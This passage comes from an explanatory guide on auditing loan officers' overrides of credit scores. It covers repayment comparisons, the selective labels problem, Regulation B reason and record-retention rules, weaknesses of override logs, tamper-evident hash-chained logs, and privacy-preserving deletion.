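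A gap that comes from the scores can still result from discrimination. The OCC warned in its 1997 appendix that disparate treatment can occur before scoring, if staff enter subjective descriptions of applicants' credit or help only some applicants improve their applications. The auditor should therefore compare the inputs with the original documents for a sample from each group. Whether the score itself is fair is a separate question, like the one in the Wells Fargo case.

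### Did the approved applicants repay?

The auditor also wants to know whether the overrides were good lending decisions. Loans just above the cutoff are the natural comparison, because they are the riskiest loans the lender approves without an officer's help.

Suppose the bad rates are the same as in the OCC-style tracking report, 7.5% for the 650 low-side approvals and 5% for 1,000 loans just above the cutoff. The z-statistic for the difference is about 2.1, so the overrides probably did somewhat worse. The 50 approvals with scores below 190 are too few to test separately.

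Repayment can also provide a rough check on fairness. If officers demanded more of group B, its approved borrowers should default less. Suppose 40 of group A's 490 loans went bad (8.2%) and 9 of group B's 160 (5.6%). That points toward stricter treatment of group B, but z is only about 1.1, so chance could explain the gap. Average default rates can mislead here too, because they depend on how many very safe applicants each group has as well as on how much risk officers would accept.

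### Refused applicants and the selective labels problem

None of these checks can show how the 3,350 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender's own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the system one wants to improve.

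Repayment outcomes can be missing for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public data from LendingClub, an online lender, which in 2012 issued 53,367 of the loans in the sample and rejected 337,277 applications. Repayment is therefore unknown for 86% of these applications. The amount recorded for a rejected application is what the person asked for, but for an issued loan it may be a smaller sum set by the credit department.

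Recording approvals and refusals in different formats can cause errors. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined a study of 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000. One of the original study's mistakes involved a duration variable whose categories differed between the accepted and rejected files. The mistake did not change the conclusions. A lender can avoid the problem by using the same format for both.

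Without assumptions about whether refused applicants would have repaid, the constructed lender can conclude very little about the bad rate for everyone in the band. Suppose 44 of the 600 approved loans in the band went bad. The overall bad rate would be 2.9% if all 900 refused applicants would have repaid and 62.9% if none would have.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that getting a single answer instead of a range requires two assumptions. The recorded information must account for who was selected, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of selection. A log that records what officers learned about refused applicants makes the first assumption more believable. The second is doubtful below 190, where the lender approves only 2% of applicants.

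A common remedy is reject inference, which estimates outcomes for refused applicants, usually from what happened to similar people who got loans. Its weakness is that the lender refused these applicants because it thought they were riskier than those it approved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of target cases, such as defaulters, that a model identifies. If 95% of borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters.

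In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues developed a reject inference method but concluded that correcting sampling bias was much more promising in model evaluation than in training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole.

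Differences between officers offer another partial remedy. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposed a method called contraction, which would work like this in the band:

1. The lender assigns files to officers at random. Out of 100 files each, a lenient officer approves 60 and a strict one approves 40.
2. The auditor takes the lenient officer's 60 loans and removes the 20 with the worst scores, leaving 40.
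3. The auditor compares defaults among those 40 with defaults among the strict officer's 40.

If 2 of the remaining 40 loans went bad, compared with 5 of the strict officer's, the score would seem to have chosen the extra refusals better than the strict officer did, though a real audit would need many more files. The method doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, but it provides no information about applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It also fails if the lender gives the hardest files to its most experienced officers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation among decision-makers to train a model, not just to evaluate one.

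A lender can fill some of the remaining gaps with random approvals or credit bureau records.

### Reasons for refusal under Regulation B

In the United States, the log also helps a lender give refused applicants accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B's rules about notices, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

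Where the reasons come from depends on the route that led to the refusal.

| Refusal by the constructed lender | Reasons to disclose |
|---|---|
| The software refuses an applicant at 178 | Factors in the score |
| The software applies a rule against recent bankruptcies | The bankruptcy |
| An officer refuses an applicant at 203, inside the band | Factors from both the score and the officer's review |
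| An officer refuses an applicant at 226 | Factors that the officer reviewed, even if the score also included them |

A log with no route field could lead the lender to give an applicant the wrong kind of reason for a refusal. If she scored 226, which passed the cutoff, and was refused because of an unverified second job, the letter should cite the job rather than the weakest parts of her score.

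The commentary does not directly address a refusal at a score of 178 that a senior reviewer confirms after reading the file. If the reviewer also relied on something outside the score, the letter should probably mention it under the general rule about factors actually considered.

A lender that bases its reasons on a score may identify them by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the minimum. Suppose an applicant has 22 points for late payments, where those people average 41, and 30 points for debts, where they average 38. If the other shortfalls are smaller, late payments and debts are the principal reasons. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

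The letter does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. But under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the refusal followed the creditor's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender may find a code such as "R01: below cutoff" useful internally, but it cannot give that code as the reason in the letter.

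The CFPB has withdrawn some of its advice on the subject. One circular, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with lenders that use AI or complex models and choose reasons from a sample checklist even when those reasons are inaccurate. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

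The regulation's 2026 amendments do not seem to have changed this duty either. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes them and mentions no change to refusal notices or record retention. It does say that the agency dropped reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must report. Outsiders will therefore have less information for comparing those lenders' refusals.

These rules, like the AI Act's right to an explanation, do little to make lenders explain approvals. The constructed lender could therefore comply with them and still have no explanation for any of its 650 overrides.

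### How long a US lender must keep the records

For consumer credit, Regulation B requires a lender to keep the following for 25 months after it notifies the applicant:

- the application and any other recorded information used to evaluate it
- data on personal characteristics collected to monitor compliance
- the notice and the statement of reasons
- any written complaint from the applicant alleging a violation

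The retention period is 12 months for most business credit. For businesses with revenue above $1 million, it can be as short as 60 days, unless the applicant asks for the reasons for the decision or asks the lender to keep the records.

A lender must keep an officer's note about an applicant's deposits if the officer used it in the evaluation, but the rule does not require the officer to write one. For decisions made entirely by software, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets a lender keep only the information it entered into the system instead of the whole application. An auditor could then rerun the score but could not check whether someone had typed the income correctly.

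A 25-month retention period is barely long enough to judge overrides, because a loan's quality can take up to two years to become clear. It is also much shorter than the five years the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants to sue, so a lender that deletes everything on schedule may be unable to defend a reasonable override.

A lender that audits its officers with planted files may be conducting a "self-test" under Regulation B. If so, it must keep records of the test's scope, method and results, and of any corrective action, for 25 months after finishing the test.

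### How logs fail

An override log omits refusals that agree with the score, so this lender's log would contain only the 650 approvals, and the auditor could not calculate any of the approval rates. The most useful addition is a full entry for each of the 900 refusals in the band, which were also officers' decisions.

Even a complete log may contain reasons that don't explain the decisions. Officers in a hurry will choose the first plausible code or paste the same sentence into every file. Repeated text is easy to find, but a better test is whether the reason separates approvals from refusals. If officers cite a steady job for 120 approvals in the band, but refused 300 people there who had been in their jobs just as long, something else must have influenced the decisions.

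Reasons written after the decision are another problem. If 200 of the 650 entries have reasons dated in the two days before an audit, officers were probably reconstructing their thinking or inventing it. Some may have already known which borrowers were paying. The lender can require a reason before the software accepts a decision, but this may produce more stock phrases. A senior reviewer who sends back vague reasons the same day would help with both problems.

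Monitoring can also discourage good overrides. Suppose the lender announces that it will audit every low-side approval, and officers respond by approving 450 applicants in the band instead of 600. The low-side override rate falls from 16.25% to 12.5%. Officers may be turning away good customers to avoid paperwork and questions, but managers might mistake the drop for better discipline.

The auditor can check for this by comparing approval rates at each score before and after the announcement. Requiring the same written reasons for refusals in the band as for approvals would also help, since refusing would no longer be easier.

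### Records that reveal tampering

Someone may also change an entry later, for example by replacing "gut feeling" with "deposits" before an audit. In an append-only log, users can add entries but cannot alter or delete them. To correct a mistake, an officer adds a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain visible.

A hash chain makes violations of this rule detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different code. The system calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

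hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

If a manager edits entry 412, its contents no longer match its hash. If he recalculates that hash, entry 413 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old one. He would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

Someone with full control of the database can rewrite the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing the actions of AI agents, acknowledges that its chain reveals a complete rewrite only if a copy of the latest hash exists outside the system. The constructed lender could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every night. If a manager then rewrote Monday's entries on Thursday, the new chain would not match the auditor's copy. He could still change Thursday's entries before that night's hash went out.

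A chain alone also doesn't reveal entries missing from the end. If someone deletes the last 20 entries, the rest still form a valid chain. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype for AI assistants used with screen sharing, detects changes and reordering but accepts an empty or shortened log. The outside copy of the latest hash solves this too, because a shortened chain would no longer contain that hash.

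*Mandato* (2026), another system for AI agents, combines batches of records into a single hash and has it sealed with a timestamp. An auditor can then check the log without trusting the company that runs it. This is probably more than a small lender needs, but it would be useful in a dispute where the lender itself is under suspicion.

None of these methods can prove that an entry was true when someone made it. If officer 27 invented the deposits, the chain preserves the false entry. The chain also cannot show who was using officer 27's login, or whether officers made decisions they never entered. To find missing entries, the auditor should compare the log with other records. Every loan on the books with a score below 210 should have a matching approval in the log, and every refusal letter should have a matching refusal.

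### Privacy and deletion

A detailed log also contains sensitive facts. An officer who explains a borrower's two late payments may write about an illness or a divorce, and many employees may be able to read the entry. It would be safer to write "documented temporary loss of income" and keep the medical letter in a restricted file.

*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete personal data while keeping a log that nobody may alter. The system encrypts the personal details and calculates the log's chain from hashes of the contents, so it can later erase the encrypted details without breaking the chain. It records the erasure as a new entry. An auditor could still verify that a decision took place and what it was, but could no longer read the details behind it.

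*Mandato* stores only a hash of each sensitive value, and the company can reveal the value later if necessary. A hash alone may not hide a short number. If monthly incomes are rounded to the nearest $50 and none exceeds $20,000, there are only about 400 possibilities, and anyone with the log could hash them all to find the match. The system should therefore add a secret random number to each value before hashing it.

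A lender can keep some fields longer than others. It could delete free text and supporting documents once the loan has a clear repayment record and the time for lawsuits has passed. It could then keep the score, route, reason code, decision and outcome for longer, without the applicant's name. In Europe, those fields would still be personal data if the lender could link them to someone, so it would need a justification for keeping them. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that knows it is under investigation for credit discrimination to keep the records until the matter is over, unless the agency or court allows otherwise.
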